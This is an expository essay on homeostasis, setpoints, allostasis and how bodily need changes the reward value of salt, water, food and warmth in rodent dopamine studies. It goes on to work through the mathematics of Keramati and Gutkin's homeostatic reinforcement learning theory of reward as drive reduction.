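# Homeostasis and the biological basis of value: can a single measure of utility capture what is good for an organism?

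## Regulation, reward and utility: what the question asks

Homeostasis means keeping internal variables, such as body temperature or blood sodium, within limits compatible with life. Animals do this partly through automatic adjustments, such as sweating and shivering, and partly through behavior, such as drinking, eating and getting out of the sun. An animal can usually do only one of these behaviors at a time, so when it has several needs, it has to put one ahead of another. Economics offers a single number, utility, for ranking what an animal does, and learning theory offers a single number, reward, for reinforcing it. Physiologists, psychologists, economists and philosophers still disagree about whether either number suits a body with many separate needs, and whether a higher number means that the animal is better off.

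The simplest case is an animal that is both hungry and thirsty, with food and water equally close. Aristotle wondered whether a person in that position would stay stuck between the two; later philosophers replaced the person with a donkey, known as Buridan's ass. *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time* (Richman, Ticea et al., 2023) tested the case in mice. Fifteen mice were kept short of both food and water and held with their heads still in front of two spouts. After a signal odour, a mouse's first lick determined whether it got water or salted liquid food. The mice took one reward in long runs and then switched abruptly, at times that the balance of needs did not determine. They did not get stuck, satisfy one need fully before turning to the other, or top up the greater need and then alternate. When hunger and thirst were about equal, a mouse repeated its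 last choice more than nine times in ten. Over many trials, a mouse took water more often the thirstier it was relative to its hunger, but its last choice predicted the next one better than its needs did.

Suppose a mouse is in the middle of a run of food. Was food the better choice on that trial? If "better" means that the mouse preferred it, the lick is the evidence, though the same mouse with nearly the same needs may pick water a few minutes later. If "better" means that food did more for its body, someone has to examine the body, and watching the spouts will not be enough. (Even the measure of need in this experiment came from behaviour: Richman and colleagues defined hunger and thirst at any moment by how much food and water the mouse went on to take before it stopped.)

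### Homeostasis and the setpoint

The French physiologist Claude Bernard wrote in 1878 that a constant internal environment is the condition for a free and independent life. He used "internal environment" to mean the fluids that bathe the tissues, chiefly blood plasma and lymph. Billman (2020), in *Homeostasis*, stresses that the stability comes first and makes the independent life possible. In 1926 the American physiologist Walter Cannon named the idea homeostasis, deliberately using the Greek word for "similar" rather than the one for "same".

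Billman divides the usual mechanism into four parts: a regulated variable, a sensor that monitors it, a comparator that checks the reading against the setpoint, and effectors that act on the variable. The setpoint is the value from which deviations are measured and corrected. The mechanism is called negative feedback because the effectors oppose the deviation. Blood pressure is a standard example. When pressure rises, receptors in the walls of large arteries fire more, a cluster of cells in the brainstem processes their signals, and nerves then slow the heart and let the blood vessels widen, which brings the pressure back down.

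For body temperature the physiologist Hammel wrote the loop in one line, which Bechtel and Bich (2024), in *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon*, reproduce:

$$R - R_0 = \alpha_R\,(T_h - T_{set})$$

Here $R$ is the present level of a response such as heat production, $R_0$ its resting level, $T_h$ the measured temperature and $T_{set}$ the setpoint. The constant $\alpha_R$ sets how strongly the response changes with the error, $T_h - T_{set}$. For heat production it is negative, since a body that is too cold has to make more heat. The response moves the temperature toward the setpoint, and as the error shrinks, the response returns toward its resting level.

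Bechtel and Bich argue that this thermostat picture owes more to the cyberneticists of the 1940s, who made negative feedback a general theory of purposeful behaviour, than to Bernard or Cannon. Cannon thought in ranges, and put the normal daily variation of human body temperature at 36.3 to 37.3 °C. A fall to 24 °C prevents activity but is not necessarily fatal, while a temperature that stays at 42 or 43 °C is dangerous because proteins in the nerve cells coagulate. The danger is therefore much closer to normal temperature on the warm side, so the number of degrees from normal is a poor guide to harm. For blood glucose, he gave an ordinary range of 70 to 130 milligrams per decilitre, with serious symptoms only at around 45, and he called the interval between 45 and 70 the margin of safety. Sennesh, Theriault and colleagues (2021), in *Interoception as modeling, allostasis as control*, use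 the term "settling range" for a band within which a variable can drift without provoking a regulatory response.

Setpoints also move. Body temperature peaks in the late afternoon and is lowest in the early morning. The shift is larger in fever. *Integrating reflex, feedback, and prediction* (Mohiyeddini and Kamel-ElSayed, 2026) describes how immune cells release signalling proteins that raise the level of prostaglandin E2 in the hypothalamus, which moves the setpoint from 37 to, say, 39 °C. The patient now shivers and reaches for blankets at 37 °C, and stops at 39. The body regulates its temperature as before, but around a higher target. A thermometer reading alone therefore does not show whether a body needs warming, because 37 °C is a deficit only for the feverish patient.

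Some physiologists doubt that setpoints exist. A thermostat has a part that holds the target value, but according to Bechtel and Bich, the physiologist Romanovsky argues that the brain has no such part. In his account, the region that Hammel took for the thermostat does not compare the temperature with a reference, and body temperature settles where several independent loops balance. Others keep the word "setpoint" as a metaphor and infer a setpoint from the level that an animal defends. This dispute matters little for most of physiology, but it matters more for a theory of value, because an observer who infers a setpoint from the level an animal defends needs further evidence to claim that the setpoint causes the animal to defend it.

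### Allostasis and interoception

A feedback loop acts only after something has gone wrong, but bodies often act earlier. Sterling and Eyer introduced the term allostasis for this anticipatory regulation in 1988, defining it as "stability through change". *Clock-driven vasopressin neurotransmission mediates anticipatory thirst prior to sleep* (2016) describes an example in mice, which drink much more shortly before their sleep period even though their bodies don't need the extra water then. Neurons in the brain's central clock cause this surge by exciting thirst neurons, and the surge did not occur when the experimenters used light to block the clock neurons' signal. Mice that were kept from drinking the extra water were significantly dehydrated near the end of their sleep.

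Similarly, a few bites of food bring on thirst. Yang, Wang and Oka (2021), in *Predicting changes in osmolality*, explain that eating and drinking also alter the release of vasopressin, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain water, before any change in the blood's water level is detectable.

The disagreement over how far allostasis differs from homeostasis is partly about terminology. Sterling wants the new concept to replace the old one. Damasio and Damasio (2015), in *Exploring the Concept of Homeostasis and Considering its Implications for Economics*, treat the two terms as synonyms, and Mohiyeddini and Kamel-ElSayed see correction and anticipation as layers of one system. The layered view seems the most sensible, since the body must still respond to a haemorrhage however well it anticipates its needs. Whatever the terminology, the mouse that drinks before sleep benefits from the water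 even though it has no present deficit to correct. Any measure of benefit based only on the body's current distance from its setpoints will miss this.

Both kinds of regulation depend on interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state. Some interoceptive signals are conscious, such as a racing heart, but *Interoception as a Mechanism Linking Anxiety, Cardiovascular Disease, and their Co-Occurrence* gives the acidity of the blood as an example of one that operates outside awareness. Sennesh and colleagues point out that the signals are noisy and ambiguous, so the brain has to infer the body's state from them. An animal's behaviour therefore tracks an estimate of its needs, which can be wrong. Richman and colleagues made mice drink when they did not need water by switching on thirst neurons with light.

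### Utility and reward

Utility has a narrower meaning in modern economics than in everyday speech. Jeremy Bentham, who made the term famous, associated it with benefit and pleasure, and the association has stuck. Economists start from preferences. If an animal's preferences are consistent, so that it does not, for example, prefer water to food, food to salt and salt to water, economists can assign each option a number so that the preferred option always has the higher one. As long as every option is certain, only the order of the numbers matters, so 1, 2, 3 works as well as 1, 50, 51.

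Choices between gambles restrict the numbers further. Suppose a thirsty rat is indifferent between a half drink for certain and a 70 per cent chance of a full drink (with nothing otherwise). If no water has utility 0 and a full drink has utility 1, the half drink has utility $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.7$. If we used 20 and 60 instead, the half drink would have utility $0.7 \times 60 + 0.3 \times 20 = 48$, and we would predict the same choices. If the rat's preferences satisfy certain axioms of consistency, they determine its utilities except for the zero point and the size of the unit, which we can choose freely, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

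Since the zero and the unit are arbitrary, the numbers cannot show that one rat gets more out of a drink than another does. They also don't explain why the rat prefers anything. It might want the water because it is dehydrated, because its circadian clock has triggered the surge in drinking before sleep, or because an experimenter is shining light on its thirst neurons. The number is 0.7 in all three cases if the rat's preferences are the same.

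Reward, by contrast, is a concept from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning and psychology that studies learning by trial and error. An agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a single number, the reward, whose total it learns to increase over time. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield ask who supplies this number. In machine learning, the researcher does. She might reward a self-driving car for reaching its destination quickly and penalize it for breaking traffic laws. In a video game, the number is the score. An animal's natural environment provides no such number. The taste of an apple is a sensation like any other, and something inside the animal has to assign it a value. Juechems and Summerfield call this the reward paradox. They propose deriving reward from the animal's own needs and goals, an idea that goes back to Clark Hull's drive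 theory of the 1940s.

An economist infers utility from an animal's preferences, whereas a modeller specifies the reward first and the agent's choices follow as it learns. The inferred utility can therefore differ from the specified reward. For example, if a half-trained agent keeps walking past the larger reward to take the smaller one, an economist would infer that the smaller one has higher utility for it.

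### Three questions

Damasio and Damasio remark in passing that the economists' "preferences" and "utility" can be related to the biologists' "need" and "reward". Perhaps they can, but the relating takes work, and it involves three questions that are easy to run together:

1. Can one number describe an organism's choices?
2. Does its body or brain compute such a number?
3. Does a higher number mean that the organism is better off?

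The mice's behaviour already makes it hard to answer the question about description with a quick yes. If the number for each option depends only on hunger and thirst, a mouse with steady needs should not switch between options, but the mice do. One can let the number depend on the previous choice as well, or use it to predict only how often the mouse takes water. Both changes are legitimate, but each makes the description easier to fit, and a description that could fit any behaviour would be worth little.

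Whether a brain computes the number is a matter of mechanism. Richman and colleagues simulated their mice with a model in which the state of the brain drifts, partly at random, over a landscape with one well for food and one for water. Greater need makes a well deeper, and the choice depends on where the state happens to be when the odour arrives. The simulated mice chose in runs much like the real ones, and chose water more often when they were thirstier. Yet at no step does the model work out a value for food and a value for water and take the larger. (It does place hunger and thirst on one landscape, with a weight to scale them, so the idea of a common scale has not gone away entirely.)

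On the question of being better off, suppose a diner always chooses salted chips over salted nuts, nuts over an apple, and chips over the apple. Assigning 3 to chips, 2 to nuts and 1 to the apple describes these choices perfectly. The diner's brain may well produce them by estimating how good each food will taste and picking the highest estimate. Or the diner may have a habit of taking chips if there are any, otherwise nuts, and otherwise the apple, without weighing the options. Both processes produce the same choices, so the same numbers describe both.

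The numbers also don't measure whether eating this way is good for the diner. Damasio and Damasio note that people enjoy eating too much salt and that it can contribute to an unhealthy rise in blood pressure. The reverse order, with the apple first, may be better for the diner's arteries. Pleasure may also be part of a good life, and may be worth the harm to the diner's health. But that is a claim about what a good life consists of, and the diner's choices would produce the same 3, 2 and 1 even if it were false.

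## How the state of the body changes what is rewarding

The diner who always takes the salted chips would probably rank the foods differently after eating a large bag of them. In 1971 the physiologist Michel Cabanac coined the word alliesthesia (roughly "changed sensation") for the way the same stimulus can be pleasant or unpleasant depending on the body's internal state. Temperature gives the clearest examples. Warmth is pleasant to a person whose body is too cold and unpleasant to one whose body is too hot, as Cabanac explained in *Sensory pleasure* (1979), and the reverse is true of cold.

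The body is too cold when its core temperature is below the setpoint, so a fever changes what feels pleasant. *The Response of Human Thermal Sensation and Its Prediction to Temperature Step-Change* gives the example of a person with a core temperature of 37.5 °C, who dislikes warmth on the skin when the setpoint is 37 °C but enjoys it when a fever has raised the setpoint to 38 °C.

According to *Effect of time-of-day on human dynamic thermal perception*, warming or cooling a single part of the body can be pleasant while core temperature stays normal, as long as the skin has drifted from its neutral temperature. Sudden relief from a local discomfort is pleasant too. Cabanac's account, which tied thermal pleasure to errors in core temperature, was therefore too narrow. Signals from the skin can change what feels good before core temperature changes, so a person can be motivated to escape a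 freezing wind before their core cools.

Cabanac and his colleagues asked people to rate how pleasant a sugar solution tasted. The ratings fell after people swallowed glucose syrup, though not among those who had been dieting for a long time. Berridge (1991), in *Modulation of Taste Affect by Hunger, Caloric Satiety, and Sensory-Specific Satiety*, notes that some later studies failed to find this effect, while many others replicated it. He was more worried that people might rate the solution as less pleasant simply because they no longer wanted to eat. Rats can't give ratings, but they react visibly to tastes. They stick out their tongues and lick their paws when they taste sugar, and they gape and shake their heads when they taste bitter quinine.

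Berridge ran sugar solutions, a mixture of sugar and quinine, and plain water into the mouths of 23 rats, half a millilitre at a time. An observer who did not know how hungry each rat was scored the videos in slow motion. A full stomach reduced the pleasure reactions to every sweet taste, whether the rats had spent an hour eating cereal mash or received 10 millilitres of sweetened milk through a stomach tube. Going 48 hours without food increased the pleasure reactions overall, while 24 hours made no difference. The disgust reactions, gaping and head-shaking, did not change, even for the mixture with quinine. A full rat therefore found sugar less pleasant but not more disgusting. A single score of pleasure minus disgust would not show which of the two had changed.

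The milk bypassed the mouth, so some signal from the stomach, gut or blood must have changed how the rats reacted to tastes within about ten minutes. In a second experiment, Berridge gave rats a filling meal of either sugar solution or milk. Their pleasure reactions to the food they had just eaten dropped further than calories alone could explain. Two rats with the same store of energy may therefore value the same food differently because their last meals differed.

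### Salt

Salt produces a more dramatic reversal. Rats reject strong salt water when they have enough sodium but seek it out when they are short of it. Experimenters can cause the shortage within a day by injecting a diuretic, which makes the kidneys excrete sodium, and can end it by giving the animals salt. Because the value of salt and water depends so closely on the balance of fluids in the body, *Parallels and Overlap* recommends them for studying how bodily need affects the brain.

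Much of this work concerns dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, a small region of the midbrain, and the dopamine they release in the nucleus accumbens, further forward in the brain. Most of these neurons become more active when an outcome is better than the animal expected and less active when it is worse. Many researchers therefore think their activity is the error signal that a reinforcement learner learns from.

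Verharen, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, recorded from dopamine neurons in six rats. A five-second tone signaled a drink, which was sugar water on three trials out of four and salt water on the others. When the rats had plenty of sodium, they drank the sugar water but left the salt water, and dopamine activity rose for sugar and fell below baseline for salt. When the same rats were short of sodium, they licked the salt water vigorously, and their dopamine neurons responded more strongly to it than to sugar.

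Ozawa, Nakagawa and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible value coding in the mesolimbic dopamine system*, kept mice short of water, then salt, then water again, and in each phase offered them single drops of water or salt solution. When the mice were thirsty, dopamine activity rose for water, while for strong salt it rose briefly and then dropped below baseline. When they lacked salt, it rose for salt and dropped for water. The first pattern returned when the mice were thirsty again. At least by this measure, water was punishing to mice that needed salt, which makes physiological sense because extra water dilutes their remaining sodium.

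These responses came within a few seconds of the lick, before the gut could have absorbed anything, and the evidence suggests that they start on the tongue. Salt-deprived mice lost their extra enthusiasm for salt when Ozawa and colleagues mixed in amiloride, a drug that blocks the channel through which sodium enters taste cells. Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, cite experiments in which amiloride on the tongue also abolished the dopamine response to salt in sodium-depleted rats. They add that such rats like lithium chloride as much as table salt, probably because the nerve fibres that respond to sodium also respond to lithium.

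Lithium does not cure a sodium shortage, and enough of it makes a rat ill. *Dopamine activity encodes the changing valence of the same stimulus* describes experiments that paired sugar solution, run into the mouth, with an injection of lithium chloride to cause illness. Afterward, the taste of sugar suppressed dopamine activity, much as quinine does. So a taste works as a quick forecast of what a food will do to the body. The forecast can be wrong, as it is for the rat that drinks lithium, and the food's later effects can change the forecast.

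An animal can also make such a forecast before it tastes anything. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013), a metal lever appeared with a sound, and rats then received a squirt of salt solution in the mouth, about three times as salty as seawater. A second lever was followed by sugar and a third by nothing. The rats soon learned to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

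After at least 50 such pairings, the experimenters gave the rats injections that brought on a sodium appetite overnight, a state these rats had never been in. The next day they presented the levers without any salt or sugar. The first time the salt lever appeared that day, the rats approached it, sniffed it, grasped it and nibbled it, and they pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour toward the sugar lever hardly changed, and they still ignored the lever that had been paired with neither. Until then, the rats had always found this salt disgusting, but when Robinson and Berridge let them taste it later that day, they reacted mostly with pleasure. Once the rats' sodium was back to normal, the salt lever lost much of its appeal again.

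If the rats had stored a value for each lever and updated it only through experience, the salt lever would have had a bad value that morning, and they would have kept avoiding it until they had tried the salt again. Instead, they must have combined what they knew about the lever with the present state of their bodies. Robinson and Berridge did not measure dopamine release, so their experiment does not show how much the dopamine neurons contributed. Cone, Fortin and colleagues (2016) measured it in the accumbens and found that sodium depletion changed the response to the taste of salt without any new experience. A cue for salt, however, evoked dopamine only after the rats had had extensive experience of salt while they found it pleasant. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because only the second study measured dopamine. Perhaps a cue can become attractive without a burst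 of dopamine, or perhaps the results differ because the experimenters trained the rats differently.

When Verharen and colleagues blocked dopamine receptors in the accumbens, salt-depleted rats wanted salt as much as before, which is further reason not to treat dopamine as the source of the reversal. They conclude that the dopamine neurons detect the change in the value of salt but that the change must arise elsewhere in the brain.

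### Water by mouth and water by tube

*Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) describes an older experiment which suggests that animals learn mainly when water or food is in the mouth, not when it reaches the body, even if the tongue only forecasts what the body will receive. Thirsty animals first learned to peck a green key for water. Then the green key stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water. For one group the water came into the mouth, and for the other it went directly into the stomach through a fistula, a surgical opening.

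The animals that got water in the mouth quickly switched to the yellow key, then slowed down as their thirst faded. Those that got it in the stomach never switched, although each peck gave them just as much of the water they needed.

Water in the stomach still counted toward satiety. In another test, the experimenters delivered water by both routes at once, in proportions that varied between groups, and all the groups stopped pecking after about the same total. Because this test mixed the routes, it does not directly show how an animal would stop if it had tasted nothing. Keramati and Gutkin's explanation is that an animal learns from the water it senses but is sated by the water it takes in. They extend this to food, noting that food injected into a vein is not rewarding and that food put into the stomach is sometimes not rewarding either.

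The qualification "in some cases" is necessary because nutrients in the gut can be rewarding without taste. De Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues (2008), in *Food Reward in the Absence of Taste Receptor Signaling*, studied mice that lacked a protein needed for tasting sweetness. The mice still came to prefer sugar water, and drinking it released dopamine in their brains. Han, Tellez and colleagues (2018), in *A Neural Circuit for Gut-Induced Reward*, used light instead of food to activate sensory neurons of the vagus nerve that run from the gut toward the brain. Mice worked to switch on the light when it stimulated the right vagus nerve, and they came to prefer flavours and places paired with that stimulation.

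Water also has a delayed effect on dopamine neurons. In *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022) asked how animals connect a taste with physiological effects that come much later. They found that many dopamine neurons in thirsty mice became active a second time after the bottle was gone, as the water was entering the blood. Salty water, which dehydrates, excited the neurons during drinking but produced no second rise.

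Mice can learn from the later signal. *Mouse study shows dopamine released in brain* (Medical Xpress, 2022) describes an experiment in which mice had two bottles of pure water, each a different colour. Whenever a mouse drank from one bottle, the researchers put a little salt into its gut. After several sessions the mice preferred the other bottle, although both drinks tasted the same. Grove and colleagues also silenced the dopamine neurons after the mice had drunk, and the mice then failed to learn which fluid rehydrated them better.

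Water in the stomach failed to teach the animals with the yellow key, perhaps because they had too little to connect the benefit with the peck. They felt nothing in the mouth when they pecked, and the water took minutes to reach the blood. Grove's mice drank from both bottles in the ordinary way, so signals from the gut only had to affect which one they preferred. The mice in the vagus experiment tasted nothing, but the light acted at once. If this explanation is right, a signal from inside the body can reward an action when it comes promptly or when a sensation in the mouth bridges the delay. This is a conjecture, since none of these experiments varied the delay and the taste separately.

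### From the blood to the dopamine neurons

Information about the body can change what is rewarding only if it reaches the neurons that deal with reward. For thirst, researchers know the first steps fairly well. Ozawa and colleagues describe a group of structures, including the subfornical organ, around a fluid-filled cavity in the middle of the brain. These structures lack the usual barrier between blood and brain, so their neurons can respond to the blood directly. Their signals converge on the median preoptic nucleus, a part of the hypothalamus that sets off the search for water. Salt appetite involves the subfornical organ too, but also depends on separate groups of neurons in the brainstem.

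Thirst neurons have to be active for water to be rewarding, but switching them off does not seem to be rewarding in itself. A drink excites a thirsty mouse's dopamine neurons, whereas Ozawa and colleagues report that switching off thirst neurons in the subfornical organ had no effect on dopamine. Thirst therefore seems to work like a gate that lets the signal from water through to the dopamine neurons. The slow dopamine response to water in the gut takes another route, through inhibitory neurons in the lateral hypothalamus. Nobody knows yet whether the fast response to water in the mouth also uses these neurons.

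Hormones also influence what is rewarding, but more slowly. A lack of sodium raises angiotensin II and aldosterone, and Robinson and Berridge's injections imitated the effects of these hormones on the rats' brains. In hunger, the best-known examples are ghrelin and leptin. Ghrelin, released by an empty stomach, makes dopamine neurons more active, and leptin, released by fat tissue, makes them less active. Duriez and colleagues note that hormones can act on dopamine neurons directly or through the circuits that regulate the body. Dopamine neurons therefore do not depend on the hypothalamus for all their information about need.

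Different needs partly share the later stages. Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues gave animals cues for food and cues for water in one recording session (*Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, a recent preprint). Overlapping sets of dopamine neurons responded to both kinds of cue, but the size of each response depended on the need the cue was relevant to. We would expect this overlap if the brain compared food and water on a common scale, but the overlap alone does not prove that it does.

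The selectivity can be finer than the difference between hunger and thirst. Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues, in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, let rats eat their fill of either food or sugar solution and then choose between the two. Dopamine release fell for whichever they had just consumed, and in rats full of food it rose for sugar. Both options supply energy, so a single hunger signal could not have moved the two responses in opposite directions. This fits Berridge's finding that rats tire of a particular food faster than they fill up on calories.

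Different needs depend on the accumbens to different degrees. When Verharen and colleagues silenced this region with drugs, rats almost stopped drinking water, taking about four licks in an hour, and thirst no longer made a clear difference to how much they drank. Their sugar intake also dropped sharply, and hunger no longer raised it. Sodium-depleted rats drank less salt water than usual, but still took more than 300 licks on average. Salt appetite can evidently drive behaviour in some way that hunger and thirst cannot.

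### Curiosity, play and company

These experiments show that what is rewarding depends on the state of the body, through several partly separate channels that work at different speeds. But they tested only rewards with an obvious connection to a bodily variable, such as salt, water, food and warmth, so they cannot show that every reward gets its value from a bodily need.

Cabanac believed that the principle extends much further, and in *Alliesthesia. Up-date of the Word and Concept* (2020) he applied it to curiosity, play, money, works of art and even grammar. He cites findings that people enjoy acquiring knowledge, that they enjoy a game more when the result they want comes quickly, and that their pleasure in money varies when they have to put up with tired muscles or uncomfortable temperatures to get it. All of this may be true, but the examples mostly show that pleasure varies with circumstances,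 and Cabanac now defines alliesthesia as more or less any change in the pleasantness of any mental process. The original, much bolder idea was that a stimulus feels good because it corrects an error in the body. A pleasure that corrects no such error would refute that idea, but under the new definition it would count as alliesthesia whenever it rose or fell.

Curiosity may well have evolved because an animal that explores when it is well fed will know where to find food when it is hungry. A defender of the original idea could therefore argue that curiosity serves the body, but this would not show that exploring rewards an animal by reducing a need it has now. The salt lever became attractive when the rats ran short of sodium and lost much of its appeal once they had enough. For curiosity, one would want to find something that runs short in the same way, and Cabanac's examples do not identify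 it.

Going without company can apparently make people crave it, as going without food does. In *Acute Social Isolation Evokes Midbrain Craving Responses Similar to Hunger* (Tomova, Wang and colleagues, 2020), 40 people spent ten hours alone on one day and ten hours without food on another, and after each they looked at pictures in a brain scanner. A region of the midbrain that contains dopamine neurons responded more to pictures of social activities after the hours alone, and more to pictures of food after the fast. But with hunger, a researcher can also test the blood to see that the body is low on fuel, whatever the person says or does. No such test exists yet for loneliness, so a setpoint for company would have to be inferred from the behaviour it is meant to explain.

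## Reward defined as the reduction of bodily need

Salt, water and warmth all become more rewarding when the body needs them. In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that they reward an animal because they reduce a need. A hungry rat that presses a lever and gets food becomes less hungry, and in Hull's theory this relief makes it more likely to press again. Hull called the motivation that comes from need "drive", and his drive reduction theory dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s.

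Counterexamples to this definition then accumulated. Animals eat, drink and shiver before they have any deficit, when doing so cannot reduce a drive and may well raise it. People work for money and rats work for a light that predicts food, although neither does anything for the body. Food that enters through a vein relieves the need for food without rewarding the animal. Keramati and Gutkin, in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011), cite an experiment in which rats quickly learned to run down an alley to drink milk but did not learn to run for milk that reached the stomach through a tube.

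Keramati and Gutkin think Hull's definition of reward is still viable. In their theory, homeostatic reinforcement learning, a learning algorithm tries to accumulate as much of Hull's reward as possible over time. Others had built similar agents. In 1994 Hugues Bersini punished a simulated agent whenever its internal variables left a safe zone, and in 2006 George Konidaris and Andrew Barto based an agent's reward on changes in its drives. Keramati and Gutkin added an explicit formula for drive and a proof about how an agent seeking this reward will behave.

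### Drive as a distance

Suppose the body regulates $N$ variables, such as temperature, water and sodium. Let $h_i$ be the present value of one of them and $h_i^*$ its setpoint. The drive is

$$D(H) = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} |h_i^* - h_i|^{\,n}\right)^{1/m}, \qquad n > m > 1.$$

In words: take each variable's deviation from its setpoint, raise it to the power $n$, add up the results and take the $m$-th root. If $n$ and $m$ were both 2, this would be the ordinary straight-line distance between the body's state and the setpoint. When the animal gets something that changes its internal state by $K$, its reward is the drive before minus the drive after:

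$$r = D(H) - D(H+K).$$

Unlike an economist's utility, this number comes from the state of the body, so an experimenter could in principle calculate it before the animal chooses anything. (The papers are inconsistent about the exponents. The 2011 paper requires $m > n$ for the same formula, which would reverse some of the results below.)

With $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, an animal that lacks 8 units of food and nothing else has a drive of $\sqrt{8^4} = 64$. Eating two units cuts the deficit to 6 and the drive to 36, a reward of 28. The next two units give a reward of 20, the two after that 12, and the last two 4. A bigger meal is therefore more rewarding, but not in proportion to its size, and the same meal is more rewarding to a hungrier animal.

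The animal will also avoid risk. Four units for certain are worth 48, while a coin flip between eight units and nothing is worth 32 on average. Losses count for more than gains, since losing two further units is worth −36. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025), a restatement of the theory, notes that people weigh losses more heavily too. But Keramati and Gutkin had conceded in 2014 that the formula does not capture how people's attitude to risk differs between gains and losses. People often gamble to escape a sure loss, whereas the formula implies that the animal should accept it, because a sure loss of two units is worth −36 and an even chance of losing four is worth −40 on average.

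Now make the animal thirsty as well, with a water deficit of 6. Its drive is $\sqrt{8^4 + 6^4} \approx 73.4$, and the same two units of food bring it down to $\sqrt{6^4 + 6^4} \approx 50.9$. The food is worth about 22.5, a fifth less than before. The root causes this: if $m$ were 1, the two needs would simply add, and thirst would make no difference to the value of food. (The 2014 paper prints this inequality with the wrong sign, though its text describes the effect correctly.)

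Needs do seem to compete in this way. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which thirst suppressed animals' responses for food and hunger suppressed their responses for water, and others in which a shortage of calcium reduced the appetite for phosphorus. Some of these results may have a simpler explanation, though. Eating makes an animal thirstier, so dry food would be worth less to a thirsty animal even if $m$ were 1.

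The formula also predicts that our hungry and thirsty animal should eat next, because two more units of water would be worth only about 7.5 to it. If it always took the larger immediate reward, it would eat until the two deficits were equal and then alternate. The mice with two spouts instead chose in long runs. An agent that learns slowly from past rewards or chooses partly at random might produce such runs, but the formula alone does not predict them.

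Earlier models multiplied the size of an outcome by the level of need, which gives nearly the same value as the formula for small outcomes but not for large ones. At a deficit of 8, the first sliver of food is worth 16 per unit, so two units are worth 32 by multiplication and 28 by the formula. Sixteen units are worth 256 by multiplication but nothing by the formula, because they would leave the animal as overfed as it had been underfed. Keramati and Gutkin therefore predict that the value of an outcome will rise with its size and then fall. Experimenters could check this by offering animals indivisible portions.

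### Why an agent that seeks this reward stays near its setpoints

A reinforcement learner tries to maximize the sum of its future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ once for every step of delay. Write $D_t$ for the drive at step $t$. The first reward is $D_0 - D_1$, the second counts as $\gamma(D_1 - D_2)$, the third as $\gamma^2(D_2 - D_3)$, and so on. Every drive after the first appears twice, once as the end of one step and once, with a slightly smaller weight, as the start of the next. Collecting the terms gives, for a life without end in which drive stays bounded,

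$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,(D_t - D_{t+1}) \;=\; D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t D_{t+1}.$$

The agent cannot change $D_0$, the drive it starts with. If $\gamma$ is below 1, it can get more reward only by reducing the sum on the right, which is the discounted total of its future drive. So the behaviour that collects the most reward also keeps the body closest to its setpoints over time, by the theory's measure of closeness.

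Without discounting, this no longer holds. With $\gamma = 1$, the factor $1-\gamma$ is zero, the intermediate drives cancel, and the total reward is the starting drive minus the final one. An animal whose drive falls from 10 to 5 to 0 then collects 10, and so does one whose drive rises from 10 to 90 before falling to 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first collects 9.5 and the second 1.

Keramati and Gutkin took this to explain why animals discount the future, since an animal that did not would have no reason to avoid the detour through 90. One reviewer of their 2014 paper, in a report published alongside it, replied that the theory had created the problem it claimed to solve. An animal that heats up to 45 °C cannot recover, so it already has a reason to avoid that route. The reviewer thought uncertainty about the future explained discounting better. The objection seems right. If reward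 were minus the current drive, instead of the change in drive, an agent with a finite life would choose the route with the lower total drive even without discounting. Keramati and Gutkin withdrew the claim that theirs was the only explanation.

Real lives also end. The proof in the 2014 paper covers only routes that finish at the setpoint, where the drive is zero. If life stops after $T$ steps somewhere else, an extra term remains:

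$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,(D_t - D_{t+1}) \;=\; D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t D_{t+1} \;-\; \gamma^T D_T.$$

The last term penalizes the agent for ending in need. Over ten steps with a discount factor of 0.9, this penalty has a weight of 0.35, while the drive at the first step has a weight of 0.1, so the agent may accept greater need along the way if that leaves it with less need at the end. Over a hundred steps, the extra weight is negligible.

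Why reward the change in drive, then, if punishing its level would lead to the same behaviour? One advantage is speed. A very thirsty animal that takes a sip is still very thirsty, and a signal based on the level of drive would punish it slightly less than before. A signal based on the change rewards it at once. Yoshida and colleagues connect this to reward shaping, a technique for helping artificial agents learn. The reward splits into two parts:

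$$D_t - D_{t+1} = (D_t - \gamma D_{t+1}) - (1-\gamma)\,D_{t+1}.$$

Adding a term like the one in the first bracket to an agent's reward often speeds up learning without changing which behaviour is best. The second part is a small punishment proportional to the drive.

### Acting before the need arises

The learning algorithm deals with two of the objections to Hull. It gives an action credit for later rewards, so money can acquire value without reducing any drive itself. If a coin reliably leads to a meal two steps later, the meal is worth 28, and the discount factor is 0.9, then the coin is worth about 22.7.

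It can also make an animal act early. Suppose a cue tells an animal that it is about to enter a cold place, which will lower its temperature by $l$ degrees one step later. It can shiver now and warm itself by $k$ degrees. With temperature as the only variable and $n = 4$, $m = 2$, the drive is the square of the error. The animal loses least if it minimizes $k^2 + \gamma(l-k)^2$, which gives

$$k = \frac{\gamma\, l}{1+\gamma}.$$

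If $\gamma$ is close to 1, the animal should warm itself by nearly half of the expected drop. When it expects to lose two degrees, being one degree too warm and then one degree too cold is better than being two degrees too cold, because $1^2 + 1^2$ is less than $2^2$. The benefit of warming early depends on the drive rising faster than the error. If the drive were proportional to the error ($n = m$), shivering early would never help.

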